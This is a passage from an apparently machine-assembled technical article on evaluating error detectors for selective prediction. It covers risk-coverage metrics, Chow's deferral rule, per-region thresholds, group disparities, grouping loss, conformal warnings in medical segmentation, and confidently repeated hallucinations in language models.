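A detector's ranking of inputs within a region affects which outputs a system accepts only if the system's threshold falls inside that region. If a hospital sends every boundary input to a specialist, a better ranking of those inputs doesn't affect which outputs it accepts, but if the specialist can review only half of them, the ranking determines how many errors go unreviewed.

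Selective prediction lets a system accept some outputs and defer the rest to a person or another system. *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-Effective Human–AI Decision-Making* (2025) describes a version with three tiers. A base language model answers first, a larger one answers if the base model's confidence is too low, and a human expert takes over if the result is still too uncertain.

Two quantities describe what happens at a given threshold:

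coverage = accepted outputs ÷ all outputs

selective risk = errors among the accepted outputs ÷ accepted outputs

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold changes. For the six images in the first section, accepting only the two with the lowest scores gives a coverage of 33% and a risk of 0. Also accepting the two images at 0.30, one of which is an error, raises the coverage to 67% and the risk to 25%. The image at 0.45 is correct, so accepting it lowers the risk to 20%. At full coverage, the selective risk equals the base model's error rate, which is 33% here.

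### Chow's rule

Suppose an accepted error costs 1 and a review costs r, and the reviewer always finds the right answer. Accepting an output with error probability p has an expected cost of p, while deferring it costs r. The cheaper choice is therefore to

defer when p > r

This is Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who worked on character recognition in the 1950s. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, cite Chow's 1970 paper for this way of weighing errors against the cost of not deciding. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, use a more general threshold that allows a different cost for each combination of decision and outcome. Applied to deferral, it is

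threshold = loss from deferring a correct output ÷ (loss from deferring a correct output + gain from deferring an error)

If a review costs £2 and an accepted error costs £50, deferring a correct output loses £2 and deferring an error saves £48. Deferring is therefore worthwhile when the probability of error is above 2 ÷ 50 = 0.04, which is the same as Chow's r. In the example of 10,000 inputs, the error rate is 1% in the easy region and 40% in the boundary region, so a system that decides by region alone should accept every easy output and defer every boundary one. That costs £2,000 for reviews and £4,500 for the 90 errors it accepts.

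Chow's rule needs a change if the reviewer can also be wrong. If the reviewer's error probability is q, deferral is worthwhile only when p − q > r. For a photograph that half of all people would call a cat and half a dog, p and q can both be 0.5, so paying for a review gains nothing. *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (2025) develops a related idea. Its predictors minimise expected regret, which is the loss beyond that of the best possible predictor, so they abstain where there is too little training data and not merely because an input is ambiguous. This suits a reviewer who has only the model's input, but a doctor who can examine the patient again may resolve an ambiguity in the original scan.

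### Review budgets in the example

Many systems have a fixed amount of reviewing time instead of a known cost per review. All the detectors below rank boundary inputs first, so if 5% of outputs are reviewed, all 500 reviews go to the 1,000 boundary inputs. If the boundary inputs are ranked in random order, the reviews catch 200 of the 400 errors there. The system then accepts 290 errors among 9,500 outputs, or 3.05%. If the order is perfect, the reviews catch all 400 boundary errors, and the system accepts only the 90 errors on easy inputs, or 0.95% of accepted outputs.

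A reviewer who checks 10% of the outputs sees the whole boundary region in either case. The remaining 9,000 outputs contain 90 errors, a selective risk of 1.0%, regardless of how outputs are ordered inside the region.

Near the boundary, detector A ranked outputs at random, while B had an AUROC of 0.90. In the easy region, A had an AUROC of 0.95 and B had 0.6. AUROC does not determine how many errors a detector finds at a given threshold, so the approximate figures below assume that, within each region, the scores of errors and of correct outputs are normally distributed with equal variance.

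| Outputs reviewed | Selective risk with A | Selective risk with B | Selective risk with perfect order in each region |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4.90% | 4.90% | 4.90% |
| 5% | 3.05% | about 1.5% | 0.95% |
| 10% | 1.00% | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| 15% | about 0.3% | about 0.9% | 0% |

B leaves half as many errors as A when the threshold falls inside the boundary region, and A leaves far fewer than B when it falls inside the easy region. At 10%, the choice makes no difference. An engineer who picked A for its higher pooled AUROC (0.954 against 0.914) would have the worse detector for any budget below 10%. In the last column, the extra reviews between 5% and 10% catch no errors. They all go to correct boundary outputs, so the system accepts fewer correct outputs and the selective risk rises slightly.

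### AURC and AUGRC

Researchers who don't know the threshold in advance often average over all of them. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. Zhou and colleagues show that it is also a weighted error rate. If u is the share of outputs with lower confidence than a given error, the error's weight is

weight = −ln(1 − u)

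An error in the middle of the confidence ranking has a weight of 0.69, while one that outranks 99% of outputs has a weight of 4.61, nearly seven times as much. The more confident error has a larger weight because it is among the accepted outputs at almost every threshold, including strict ones at which the system accepts few other outputs.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) gives confident errors too much weight. In one of their tests on CIFAR-10, one classifier was more accurate than another and its score ranked errors better, but its AURC was worse. Much of the difference came from four of its 446 errors, all among the most confident 27% of outputs. The most confident errors were on ambiguous or wrongly labelled images, so AURC can magnify the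 effect of labelling mistakes in the test set.

Their alternative uses the generalized risk, which divides the accepted errors by all outputs instead of by the accepted ones, and so equals selective risk times coverage. The area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC) averages this risk over all levels of coverage. Each error then has weight u, so an error ranked above 99% of outputs counts about twice as much as one ranked in the middle.

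AUGRC has an exact relation to AUROC. Placing the threshold at the score of one randomly chosen output gives every level of coverage an equal chance. AUGRC is therefore the probability that a second random output is an error and has higher confidence than the first. If the first output is correct, the detector has misordered an error and a correct output, which contributes (1 − AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc), where acc is the base model's accuracy. If both are errors, each is equally likely to have the higher confidence, which contributes half of (1 − acc)². Together,

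AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + (1 − acc)² ÷ 2

AUGRC improves both when a system makes fewer errors and when it ranks them better, so unlike AUROC it can be used to compare systems with different base models. Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six datasets and found that replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three methods on five of them.

For a fixed base model, though, acc is a constant. AUGRC then falls in a straight line as pooled AUROC rises, so it puts detectors in exactly the same order. With an accuracy of 0.951, the example gives

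A: 0.0459 × 0.0466 + 0.0012 = 0.0033

B: 0.0856 × 0.0466 + 0.0012 = 0.0052

A has the better AUGRC despite ranking boundary outputs at random. A also has the better AURC, roughly 0.004 compared with 0.008 for B under the normal-curve assumption, because B's confident errors in the easy region carry large weights. Both metrics average over every budget, including many that no one would use. If an evaluator knows that the reviewer can check between 2% and 8% of outputs, they can average over that range alone, as Traub and colleagues suggest when some levels of coverage are irrelevant.

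### One threshold, several regions

Once a system has a threshold, an evaluator can count what it does in each region. Four figures are enough. Coverage and selective risk are as before, but within the region. Recall and the false-alarm rate are the region's true-positive and false-positive rates, with each deferral counted as a flag. With 5% reviewed, the example gives:

| Detector and region | Coverage | Recall | False-alarm rate | Selective risk |
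|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, boundary | 50% | 50% | 50% | 40% |
| A, easy | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| **A, all inputs** | 95% | 41% | 3.2% | 3.05% |
| B, boundary | 50% | about 87% | about 25% | about 10% |
| B, easy | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| **B, all inputs** | 95% | about 71% | about 1.6% | about 1.5% |

With detector A, two in five of the accepted boundary outputs are wrong, even though the overall selective risk is only 3.05%. Half of the region's outputs go to review, but the error rate among the other half is no lower than in the region as a whole.

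Unlike AUROC, the overall coverage, recall, false-alarm rate and selective risk are weighted averages of their regional values. Each region is weighted by its number of inputs for coverage, errors for recall, correct outputs for the false-alarm rate, and accepted outputs for selective risk. An evaluator can therefore trace any change in an overall figure to a region.

The table also shows that a good AUROC in a region does not ensure good recall there. Detector A has an AUROC of 0.95 in the easy region but catches none of the errors there, because the threshold lies above every easy score. Even a detector with an AUROC of 1 in both regions can fail this way. If it ranks all boundary inputs above the easy ones and the reviewer checks 10% of outputs, its recall is 100% near the boundary and 0% in the easy region. The reviewer checks 600 correct boundary outputs and misses all 90 easy errors.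 With a separate threshold for each region, 490 reviews would have caught every error. Conformal methods are one way to set these thresholds.

AUROC doesn't measure how a region's scores compare with the shared threshold. Adding the same amount to every score in a region leaves the AUROC within that region unchanged but can move the region's recall anywhere from 0 to 100%. So an evaluator who reports AUROC by region should also report recall and false alarms by region at the threshold the system will use.

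### Groups that deferral leaves behind

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this problem early on with real data in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. They used five datasets in which a model can learn a misleading shortcut. In one, the model looks for fluid around the lung in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so the model can learn to look for tubes and miss the patients for whom a diagnosis matters most, those who have the fluid but no tube yet.

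The researchers formed a group for each combination of the correct label and the shortcut feature, then applied one confidence threshold to everyone. As the threshold rose, average accuracy among accepted outputs improved on all five datasets. The group with the lowest accuracy at full coverage did much less well:

| Dataset and task | Accuracy in the worst group as coverage fell |
|---|---|
| CelebA, hair colour in photographs | fell |
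| Waterbirds, type of bird | rose in places and fell in others |
| CheXpert-device, fluid around the lung | rose in places and fell in others |
| CivilComments, toxic comments | rose in places and fell in others |
| MultiNLI, whether one sentence follows from another | rose slowly |

On MultiNLI, lowering overall coverage from 100% to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group but from 77% to 95% in the next worst. Selective risk fell by less than a third in the worst group and by more than three-quarters in the next worst.

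Part of such a gap could arise because the groups start with different error rates. Jones and colleagues therefore compared each system with a random reference. At every threshold, the reference accepts as many right and as many wrong outputs as the system does, but it chooses them at random, regardless of group. On average, its recall and false-alarm rate are therefore the same in every group. The systems did substantially worse than the reference on the worst groups, so using one threshold for all groups added to the initial disparity.

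Their explanation uses a signed confidence, which is positive if the output is right and negative if it is wrong. (They call it the margin, though it differs from the margin between a model's first and second choices.) The system defers outputs near zero and accepts those at either extreme. Suppose the signed confidence in one group follows a normal curve with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1, and in another group one with a mean of −0.5 and the same standard deviation. Accepting only outputs with a confidence of at least 1 has opposite effects:

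| Mean signed confidence | Accuracy at full coverage | Coverage at the threshold | Accuracy among accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 93% | 70% | 99% |
| −0.5 | 31% | 38% | 18% |

In the second group, errors tend to have higher confidence than correct outputs, so the detector's within-group AUROC is below 0.5. Jones and colleagues prove that for a broad family of symmetric distributions, including the normal, a stricter threshold always raises accuracy on accepted inputs if accuracy at full coverage is above 50%, and always lowers it if accuracy at full coverage is below 50%. The result fits CelebA, where the worst group's accuracy was below 50%. It doesn't cover Waterbirds or CheXpert-device, where the distributions were asymmetric.

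Training models to minimise the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss can reduce the problem. Models trained this way had similar accuracy across groups at full coverage, and deferral then helped the worst group on every dataset. Small gaps relative to the reference remained on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device. The method requires group labels during training, so an engineer would need to identify the vulnerable groups beforehand.

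The models in these experiments are old, but newer work finds related differences between groups. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) tested XGBoost, a classifier built from many decision trees, on survey respondents grouped by ethnicity and education. In nine of the groups, average confidence ranged only from 0.560 to 0.582 while accuracy ranged from 0.482 to 0.548, so average confidence gave little indication of which groups the model served badly. Overconfidence, measured as average confidence minus accuracy, ranged from 0.017 to 0.116 across groups. The paper also tested a conformal method, which outputs a set of possible labels meant to include the right one at a chosen rate. The most overconfident group, Hispanic respondents with a college degree, was among the three served worst when all groups shared one conformal threshold. Its sets included the right label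 88.7% of the time, short of the target.

### The gap to ideal ordering

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measure how far a system falls short of an ideal one that accepts every correct output before any error. If the base model's accuracy is a, the ideal system's accuracy at coverage c is 1 if c ≤ a, and a ÷ c otherwise. The gap is the ideal accuracy minus the real system's accuracy at the same coverage.

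In the example, the base model is right on 95.1% of inputs, so an ideal system makes no errors at 95% coverage. The gap from the ideal at that coverage is therefore the selective risk from the earlier table, which is 3.05 percentage points for A and about 1.5 for B. Part of each gap may be unavoidable, because the ideal ordering uses the actual outcomes, which are not available to a detector in advance. B's result shows that at least half of A's gap is avoidable.

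Rabanser and Papernot bound the gap by a sum of five terms:

gap ≤ Bayes noise + approximation error + ranking error + sampling error + optimisation error and shift

Bayes noise arises when the input does not fully determine the label. Approximation error comes from a base model too simple for the task. Ranking error is the accuracy lost by not accepting the outputs most likely to be right. Sampling error comes from a finite test set. The last term covers imperfect training and differences between the training data and the data seen in deployment.

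The formula is more useful for listing causes than for calculating exactly how much each one contributes. In the two-class version, the approximation term is the average difference between the probability that the model is right and the probability that the label is 1. If an input certainly has label 0 and the model labels it correctly, this difference is 1, the largest possible value, even though the model has made no mistake.

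The experiments support the list, and one of them amounts to a test by stratum. Rabanser and Papernot took versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 that people had relabelled and looked separately at the 10%, 25% and 50% of images with the noisiest labels. More noise consistently lowered accuracy at a given coverage. More capable networks came closer to the ideal on CIFAR-100 and on photographs of cars. The gap to the ideal grew as the researchers corrupted the images more severely, and it also grew when they switched to tissue images from a different hospital.

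Their most practical finding is that recalibration does little to narrow the gap. Any method that replaces each score with an increasing function of itself preserves the order of the scores, so the system accepts the same outputs at a given coverage. Temperature scaling can reorder a few outputs when there are more than two classes, but the effect is small. On CIFAR-100, it made confidences much more accurate but left the gap almost unchanged. Ensembles of five networks, which do reorder outputs, reduced the gap the most.

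Results on language models fit this. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) tested three methods of recalibrating confidences in cascades that pass uncertain questions from one model to another. A measure of the cascade's performance varied little between methods. It rounded to 0.701 throughout on exam questions, and ranged from 0.749 to 0.759 on school mathematics and from 0.661 to 0.690 on programming problems. Histogram binning, which gives every output in a range of scores the same value, did slightly worse than the other methods on all three, as one would expect from a method that discards the order within each range.

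Recalibrating each region separately can help when a shared threshold is too high for one region and too low for another, but detector A would still accept or defer boundary outputs at random.

### Errors hidden inside calibration bins

A detector's probabilities can be correct on average and still lead to bad decisions. Suppose 4.9% of 10,000 outputs are wrong and a detector gives every output an error probability of 0.049, so it is perfectly calibrated. If a review costs £2 and an error costs £50, Chow's threshold is 0.04, and the system defers every output, for a total cost of £20,000. Distinguishing boundary inputs from easy ones would reduce the total to £6,500.

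Perez-Lebel and colleagues measure this hidden variation by the grouping loss. For all outputs that receive the same score s, it is

grouping loss at s = variance of the true error probabilities among outputs with score s

In the example, it is 0.9 × 0.1 × (0.40 − 0.01)² = 0.0137. They show that the regret of a decision, its expected cost beyond that of the best decision, has two parts:

regret = regret from miscalibration + regret from grouping

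Recalibrating the scores removes the miscalibration part. Moving the threshold also removes it if higher scores go with higher error rates. Neither can remove the grouping part, because outputs with the same score always get the same decision.

Whether grouping loss raises costs depends on the threshold. Suppose half the boundary inputs have an error probability of 0.1 and half have 0.7, but the detector gives them all 0.4. If a review costs £2, it is right to defer them all, so the hidden variation adds no cost. If a review costs £10, the threshold rises to 0.2. Deferring all 1,000 inputs then costs £10,000, while accepting those at 0.1 would reduce the total to £7,500. Hidden variation affects the decision only when the true probabilities lie on both sides of the threshold. Similarly, ranking inputs within a region matters only when the threshold falls within that region's range of scores.

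Perez-Lebel and colleagues therefore derive upper and lower limits on the regret from the average error rate, the grouping loss and the threshold. Let m be the true error rate among outputs with a given score, and t the threshold. If m is at least t, the lower limit is

regret from grouping ≥ cost of an error × (grouping loss − (1 − m) × (m − t))

or zero if the bracket is negative. For the detector that gives every output 0.049, the limit works out at about £2,600 over the 10,000 outputs. The actual regret is £13,500, so the limit is far from exact here, but it is enough to show that recalibration would not solve the problem. In experiments on language tasks, such limits identified cases where further training of a model improved decisions more than recalibration alone.

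The grouping loss has to be estimated because no one can observe true error probabilities. Varoquaux (2025) describes how to do this in the talk *Uncertainty in the LLM era*. A decision tree fitted on one part of the data divides the inputs into small regions, and the rest of the data is used to measure the error rate in each region. If outputs with the same score have different error rates in different regions, the variance of those rates is part of the grouping loss, but it does not include variation within regions. An evaluator's boundary and easy strata can serve as a very coarse division of this kind.

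Another way to look for hidden variation is to train a second model to predict the first one's loss. *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (2025) shows that the second model's advantage over the first model's own estimate corresponds to miscalibration within subgroups. Its experiments tested this on several kinds of base model, with 13 subgroups on one dataset and 15 on another. But if the second model does no better, it may just have lacked the features or data to find the difference.

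*Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification To Improve Decisions From Black-Box Models* (Melo, Varoquaux and Le Morvan, 2026) improves the estimates of the grouping loss and of the excess cost of decisions, and applies them to language models answering questions. The paper reports substantial grouping loss, which was lower in larger models and in models trained to follow instructions. Because the estimates are local, they can also identify the kinds of question on which a model is consistently overconfident or underconfident.

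Melo and colleagues then built cascades that pass a question to a stronger model when the estimated excess cost of keeping the current answer is high. These cascades were more accurate and less expensive than competing methods. Varoquaux uses two questions to explain why total uncertainty is a poor guide for such a system. No language model, small or large, has the information to answer what shirt he is wearing today, so passing that question on wastes money. But if a small model is uncertain about Einstein's date of birth, a larger one can probably give it correctly.

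## Are the most dangerous errors near the boundary?

Errors are usually most common near the boundary, but the most harmful ones may be elsewhere. The harm from an error also depends on how serious its consequences are and whether anyone notices it. A low-confidence error near the boundary often goes to a reviewer, while a confident error far from the boundary usually goes through without review.

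### Number, cost and chance of going unnoticed

For any region,

expected harm = number of errors × chance that an error goes unnoticed × average cost of an unnoticed error

The average cost has to cover only the unnoticed errors, because the costliest errors may also be the hardest to notice.

In the example of 10,000 inputs, suppose a reviewer corrects every error they see. The last column shows how harmful an easy error must be, relative to a boundary error, before easy errors do more harm in total.

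| Outputs reviewed | Unnoticed boundary errors | Unnoticed easy errors | Break-even relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 400 | 90 | 4.4 |
| 5%, with detector A | 200 | 90 | 2.2 |
| 5%, with detector B | about 50 | 90 | about 0.6 |
| 10%, with either | 0 | 90 | 0 |

Without review, the boundary region does more total harm unless each easy error is over four times as harmful as a boundary error. With detector B and a 5% review budget, the easy region does more total harm even if all errors are equally harmful. If reviewers miss one error in five, 80 boundary errors remain after a 10% review, and the easy region does more total harm only if each easy error is more than 0.9 times as harmful as a boundary error. That threshold would be 0 if reviewers caught every error.

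Unequal costs also change which outputs are worth reviewing. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) notes that a single confidence threshold is not generally the best choice when errors differ in cost. Suppose a review costs £2 and is always right, a boundary error costs £10 and an easy error costs £500. Chow's threshold is 0.2 near the boundary and 0.004 in the easy region. The error rate in the easy region is 0.01, which is above the threshold, so the system should send all 9,000 easy outputs to review. That costs £18,000 and prevents £45,000 of losses.

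The group with the highest rate of unnoticed errors can contain only a minority of them. *Spatial Action Review* (2026) audits a system that answers questions about electron-microscope images and points to a place in the image. In a silent failure, the answer in words is right but the point misses its target. Questions about whether a structure was present had the highest failure rates, from 47% to 74% depending on the dataset, but there were only 42 of them. Questions about location had rates of 24% to 33% and accounted for 101 of the 148 silent failures.

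### The case for the boundary

Errors are dense near the boundary, as in the DNA test described earlier. Paul and colleagues found that 78% of the wrong pixels on skin images and 62% of those on breast ultrasound scans were within 5 pixels of the model's predicted outline. A reviewer will find more errors per hour there than anywhere else.

Outputs near the boundary are also unstable. Two scans of the same patient, taken minutes apart, can fall on opposite sides of it and lead to different treatment. An attacker can change the output by altering the input only slightly.

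How much harm a boundary error does depends on why the input is near the boundary. If doctors start a treatment when a measurement reaches 50, a patient at 49 and a patient at 51 probably benefit from it about equally, so misclassifying either one does little harm. A blurred scan that could show either a tumour or a harmless cyst is also near the boundary, but if it shows a tumour, missing it is as harmful as missing a clear one.

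### Unknown unknowns

The argument that the most dangerous errors lie away from the boundary is older than today's neural networks. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) distinguished known unknowns, errors on inputs where the model has low confidence, from unknown unknowns, where it is confident and wrong. It considered a classifier that kept advertisements off web pages with hate speech. Such pages made up less than 0.1% of the web. If the classifier missed 5% of them, an auditor who checked random pages would have to read about 20,000 to find one miss.

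Auditors usually sample more heavily from low-confidence outputs, but this mostly finds errors near the boundary. Attenberg and colleagues instead paid people up to 50 cents for each page they found that the classifier mislabeled, with larger payments for more confident errors. On hate speech, the classifier mislabeled 27% of the pages people submitted, compared with 9% of a sample spread evenly across confidence levels. On adult content, the figures were over 25% and 16%. A quarter of the errors people found were offensive pages that the classifier labeled harmless with full confidence.

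That quarter doesn't measure how common confident errors are, because the payments encouraged people to look for them. But the experiment shows that ordinary people could find many confident errors that the usual audit missed. The errors also followed patterns, since a new model trained on some of the submitted pages could classify the others well. That model did poorly on errors from the usual audit, so the two methods had found errors in different parts of the input space.

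Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, explain how such patterns can arise. If every dog in the training photographs is black and every cat is white or brown, a classifier can learn to use colour alone. It will then call a white dog a cat with high confidence. By the model's own measure, the white dog lies far from the boundary. (*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) uses "unknown unknowns" more broadly, for anything a model lacks knowledge of without any sign of the gap, including classes absent from its training.)

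Their search method groups confident predictions by similarity, checks a few from each group and returns to the groups where it finds errors. On photographs of cats and dogs, it did better than checking the least confident of these predictions first. It used many of its checks on white chihuahuas and brown dogs, which were missing from the training data, and fewer on white cats, which were included. But any prediction with confidence above 0.65 counted as confident in the experiments, so a typical detector would rate some of these errors as fairly uncertain.

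Uncertainty can reveal so-called silent failures, but it can also raise many false alarms. *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation* (2026) used entropy to find scans on which the outline of the hippocampus, a small structure in the brain, was badly wrong. Entropy caught 91.7% of these failures, but only 44.2% of the scans it flagged were failures. In 100 scans, a clinician would have to check about 35 to find 15 failures.

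### RACE-Triage: one threshold or two

In November 2026, Paul and colleagues tested whether a threshold for the whole image protects against errors far from the boundary. Their method, RACE-Triage, leaves a segmentation unchanged and marks pixels for a reviewer to check. A second network uses the image, the first model's output and the distance to the predicted outline to estimate the chance that each pixel is mislabeled. The method marks every pixel whose estimate reaches a threshold.

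Conformal risk control sets that threshold using images with known errors that neither network trained on. For each image, it calculates the missed share, which is the share of wrong pixels that get no warning. Lowering the threshold can only reduce this share or leave it unchanged. The method chooses the highest threshold at which

(sum of the missed shares of n images + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ target

The added 1 allows for a new image on which the warnings miss every error. With a target of 20%, the average share of errors missed can be at most 19.4% with 128 images and 18.4% with 49. With four images, the warnings must not miss any errors.

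If new images come from the same source as these calibration images, the expected missed share is no higher than the target. This guarantee applies to the average over new images and possible calibration sets, so the missed share on a single image can be much higher. It also doesn't restrict where in the image the missed errors lie. Suppose an image has 90 wrong pixels near the outline and 10 far from it. Missing 10 of the 90 and all of the other 10 gives a missed share of 20%.

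Paul and colleagues compared a single threshold with a separate one for each region. The boundary band contained all pixels within 5 pixels of the predicted outline. They set each region's threshold using only calibration images with errors in that region, so images without such errors could not lower the average. The test sets had 325 skin images and 98 breast ultrasound scans.

| Images and thresholds | Missed, all errors | Missed in the band | Missed outside the band | Share of image with warnings |
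|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, one threshold | 18.1% | 13.7% | 31.8% | 9.8% |
| Skin, separate thresholds | 19.0% | 18.8% | 19.3% | 11.4% |
| Ultrasound, one threshold | 17.9% | 11.8% | 36.4% | 15.1% |
| Ultrasound, separate thresholds | 18.8% | 17.6% | 20.9% | 20.0% |

The single threshold met its overall target on both sets but missed about a third of the errors outside the band. Separate thresholds brought the miss rate close to 20% in both regions. The 20.9% on ultrasound is slightly above the target, which the guarantee allows for a single test set, and it comes from only 52 scans with errors outside the band. The ultrasound data also lack patient identifiers, so several scans may come from one person, while the guarantee there assumes the scans are independent.

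Separate thresholds added warnings to 1.6% of the average skin image and 4.9% of the average ultrasound scan. One ultrasound scan in twenty had warnings on more than 38.5% of its area, up from 27.2% with a single threshold. The extra area alone does not explain the improvement. When Paul and colleagues put warnings on the same number of pixels in each image but chose the highest-ranked ones, they still missed 28.4% of the outside errors on skin and 26.2% on ultrasound.

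Ordinary uncertainty scores did much worse away from the outline. When each score could mark exactly 10% of every image, entropy found 21% of the wrong pixels outside the band on skin images and 15% on ultrasound, while the second network found 53% and 43%.

The thresholds did not transfer to another hospital's data. On 200 skin images from that hospital, they missed 21.4% of errors in the band and 26.2% outside it, both above the target. The researchers then repeatedly split these images in half, reset the thresholds on one half and tested them on the other. The missed share fell to an average of 19.1% in the band and 19.3% outside it, and the area with warnings rose from 13.9% to 16.2%. In 41% of the splits, the missed share outside the band was still above 20%.

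Both policies missed some confident errors. In one image, the model marked a compact false lesion far from the real one. Its edge lay in the boundary band and received a warning, but its interior received none. In another image, the model missed a small lesion completely, and the second network gave it only a weak score. Catching such errors requires a better error score, since a threshold low enough to include them would flag much of the image.

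### Confident errors in retinal images

In the April 2026 study of retinal vessels, Maganti sorts segmentation errors into three types. Errors at vessel edges are the most common, and test-time augmentation marks them as uncertain. Where the model misses a thin vessel, both augmentation and dropout give higher uncertainty. In the third type, the model confidently labels a bright artefact, such as a reflection, as a vessel. In an appendix, Maganti calls these "the most dangerous errors for clinical use" because neither method reliably catches them.

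In the main text, however, Maganti says the errors that matter in screening are thin vessels that the model confidently labels as background. Both statements treat confident errors as the worst, but they are judgements about danger, not measurements, because Maganti gives no count of either type of error and no estimate of its clinical harm.

One of the study's deferral rules makes confident errors harder to catch. It multiplies a pixel's uncertainty by one minus its confidence, where confidence is 0 at a predicted probability of 0.5 and 1 at a probability of 0 or 1. Two pixels with an uncertainty of 0.05 get scores of 0.048 and 0.008 if their predicted probabilities are 0.52 and 0.92. With augmentation, this rule reduced the error rate among accepted pixels by 55% while deferring only 12% of pixels. But it does so by prioritising pixels near the model's decision boundary for deferral, so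 a confidently mislabelled artefact ranks lower, which is not visible from the 55% reduction alone.

A test based on the predicted outline can count such an artefact as a boundary error. The model draws an outline around the artefact, so every part of an artefact less than about 10 pixels wide lies within 5 pixels of a predicted edge.

### Wrong answers that a model repeats

For a language model, the nearest counterpart to a confident prediction is an answer that stays the same when the model tries again. In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan, A and colleagues (2026) asked four models factual questions from three datasets and sampled three answers to each. They counted a question as a hallucination if none of the three contained the right answer. They called the hallucination a Ghost if at least two of the answers matched, and Flickering if all three differed. In one Ghost, a model said all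 three times that Masahito Noto, a footballer, plays baseball.

The researchers then measured how well several scores separated each kind from correctly answered questions. The ranges cover all the models and datasets tested:

| Error score | AUROC, Ghost | AUROC, Flickering |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among the short answers | 0.34 to 0.55 | 0.80 to 0.96 |
| Differences in wording among full responses | 0.46 to 0.75 | 0.69 to 0.88 |
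| Differences in meaning among full responses | 0.53 to 0.81 | 0.63 to 0.89 |
| Changes in confidence while writing one response | 0.60 to 0.79 | 0.64 to 0.89 |

The first row is circular, as Darshan and colleagues point out, because agreement among the short answers also defines the two kinds of error. The next two scores don't use that agreement, and Flickering errors were still easier to detect in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. But these scores also measure how much the responses vary, so they are not fully independent of the definition.

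The last row is a stronger test because it does not compare responses with each other. It covers only two diffusion language models, LLaDA and Dream, which fill in a whole answer over many steps. The gap was statistically significant on all three datasets for LLaDA but on only one for Dream. The AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.79 also show that repeated errors are detectable to some extent with the right information.

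The mix of the two kinds can change the overall AUROC even if detection of each kind stays the same. Both kinds face the same set of correct outputs, so

overall AUROC = Ghost share × Ghost AUROC + Flickering share × Flickering AUROC

With disagreement as the score, the results on trivia questions were:

| Model | Ghost share of hallucinations | AUROC, Ghost | AUROC, Flickering | Overall AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
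| LLaDA | 77.4% | 0.506 | 0.963 | 0.609 |
| Dream | 30.3% | 0.511 | 0.881 | 0.769 |

Overall detection AUROC is much higher for Dream than for LLaDA because a smaller share of Dream's errors are Ghosts. Detection on Dream is practically the same as on LLaDA for Ghost errors and worse for Flickering ones. With LLaDA's mix of errors, Dream's overall AUROC would be only 0.595.

The Ghost share ranged from 16% to 77% across all models and datasets. It depends partly on how strictly the researchers match answers. A stricter rule lowered LLaDA's share on trivia from 77% to 44%. The share also depends on both the model and the question. Of 347 questions that both diffusion models got wrong, 181 were Ghosts for LLaDA and Flickering for Dream, and only 17 were the reverse.

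Other studies also find many errors that repeated sampling cannot reveal. *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (2026) examined systems that look up information before answering. With five samples per question, disagreement among the samples could reveal at most 41% of errors when the system searched text passages and 58% when it used a knowledge graph (a database of linked facts). For the remaining errors, all five samples agreed. A wrong answer from the knowledge graph also came with matching names and a traceable source, which could make a human reviewer less likely to question it.

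Ganesh and Shokri (2026) conclude in *Rethinking Hallucinations* that detection methods respond to consistency, not correctness. A medical case study in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that more self-consistent models were more vulnerable to mistakes confirmed by clinicians, even after controlling for benchmark performance. Stability is therefore weak evidence that an answer is safe to use.

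### The costs behind a threshold

Pooling hid a weakness inside the boundary region for detector A and outside the boundary band for the single threshold in RACE-Triage. An evaluator can't tell from a pooled figure where the weakness is, and so needs the results for both regions. To judge which region is more dangerous, the evaluator also needs to state how much harm an error does in each.

The thresholds for checking pixels imply a relative weight for missed errors, even when a policy doesn't state one. On skin images, the separate thresholds in RACE-Triage were 0.26 in the band and 0.12 outside it. By Chow's rule, checking a pixel with a 26% chance of being wrong is just worthwhile if a missed error is 3.8 times as bad as a check. At 12%, a missed error must be 8.3 times as bad. If the estimated chances are accurate, the thresholds give a missed error outside the band about 2.2 times the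 weight of one inside it. On ultrasound, the ratio is about 2.4.

Those ratios result from setting the same 20% target for both regions. Paul and colleagues argue that errors outside the band often matter more, since they can change the number of lesions or leave a part missing, while an error at the edge changes the area by a few pixels. They did not measure the clinical consequences of either kind of error, and they recommend setting the target according to the consequences of a missed error. The target has a large effect on the workload. Lowering it from 20% to 10% in both regions would raise the area with warnings from 11.4% to 18.9% on skin images and from 20.0% to 30.9% on ultrasound.

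## How should a test by region be designed and reported?

An evaluator should plan the test around the decision that the detector will support, and should fix the regions before looking at any results. In order, the steps are:

1. Write down the decision, for example which 5% of outputs a specialist will review, and whether the system will use one threshold or one for each region.
2. Choose the rule that divides the inputs, and its cut-offs. The rule should use something other than the score under test, such as human votes, to avoid the circularity described earlier.
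3. Count the errors and correct outputs in each stratum. If a stratum has too few errors, collect more data or merge it with the next one before calculating any AUROC.
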